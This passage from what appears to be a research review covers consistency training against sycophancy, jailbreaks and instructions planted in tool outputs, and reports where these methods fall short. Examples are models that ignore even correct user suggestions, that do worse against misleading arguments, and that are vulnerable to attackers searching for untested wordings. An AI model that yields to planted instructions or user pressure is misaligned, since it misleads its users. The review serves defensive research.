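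*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) makes this objection in its title. It cites an experiment by Tang and Khanna, who trained two reasoning models with a target equivalent to BCT's. The models then agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports a related failure, in which BCT made the model 14.4 points worse on prompts that contain a misleading argument, apparently because the model had learned to engage politely with other views when it should have pushed back.

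The choice of training examples can make the problem worse. Chua and colleagues picked suggestions at random so that the model would learn to ignore them. Irpan and colleagues describe a training set in which the user always prefers a wrong answer. A model could do well on such data by avoiding whatever the user suggests, and it would also score well on a test that uses only wrong suggestions. Planted instructions in tool outputs suit a consistency penalty better, because the clean text still contains all the legitimate information.

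### A list of rewrites is not a worst case

Most of these methods train on a fixed list of changes, with no inner maximisation, so the list's variety matters a great deal. When Chua and colleagues used one wording of the user's suggestion instead of 64, the improvement on other hints shrank from 37% to 20%, not far above the control's 12%. Irpan and colleagues included jailbreaks in their tests that weren't used in training, but an attacker can look for wordings outside those tests. Even the best methods in Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison left a gap of 40% to 57% between the best and worst templates, and those templates weren't written to make the model fail.

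Prompts have no obvious equivalent of the radius ε, since adding the word "not" can reverse a question while a complete rewording can leave its meaning intact. Hejabi and colleagues describe latent adversarial paraphrasing, which searches for the worst change to the model's internal representation within limits meant to preserve the meaning, then trains on the result. It improved worst-case performance by about 0.5% to 4%. As with perturbed embeddings in SMART, the change it finds may not correspond to any prompt a user could type.
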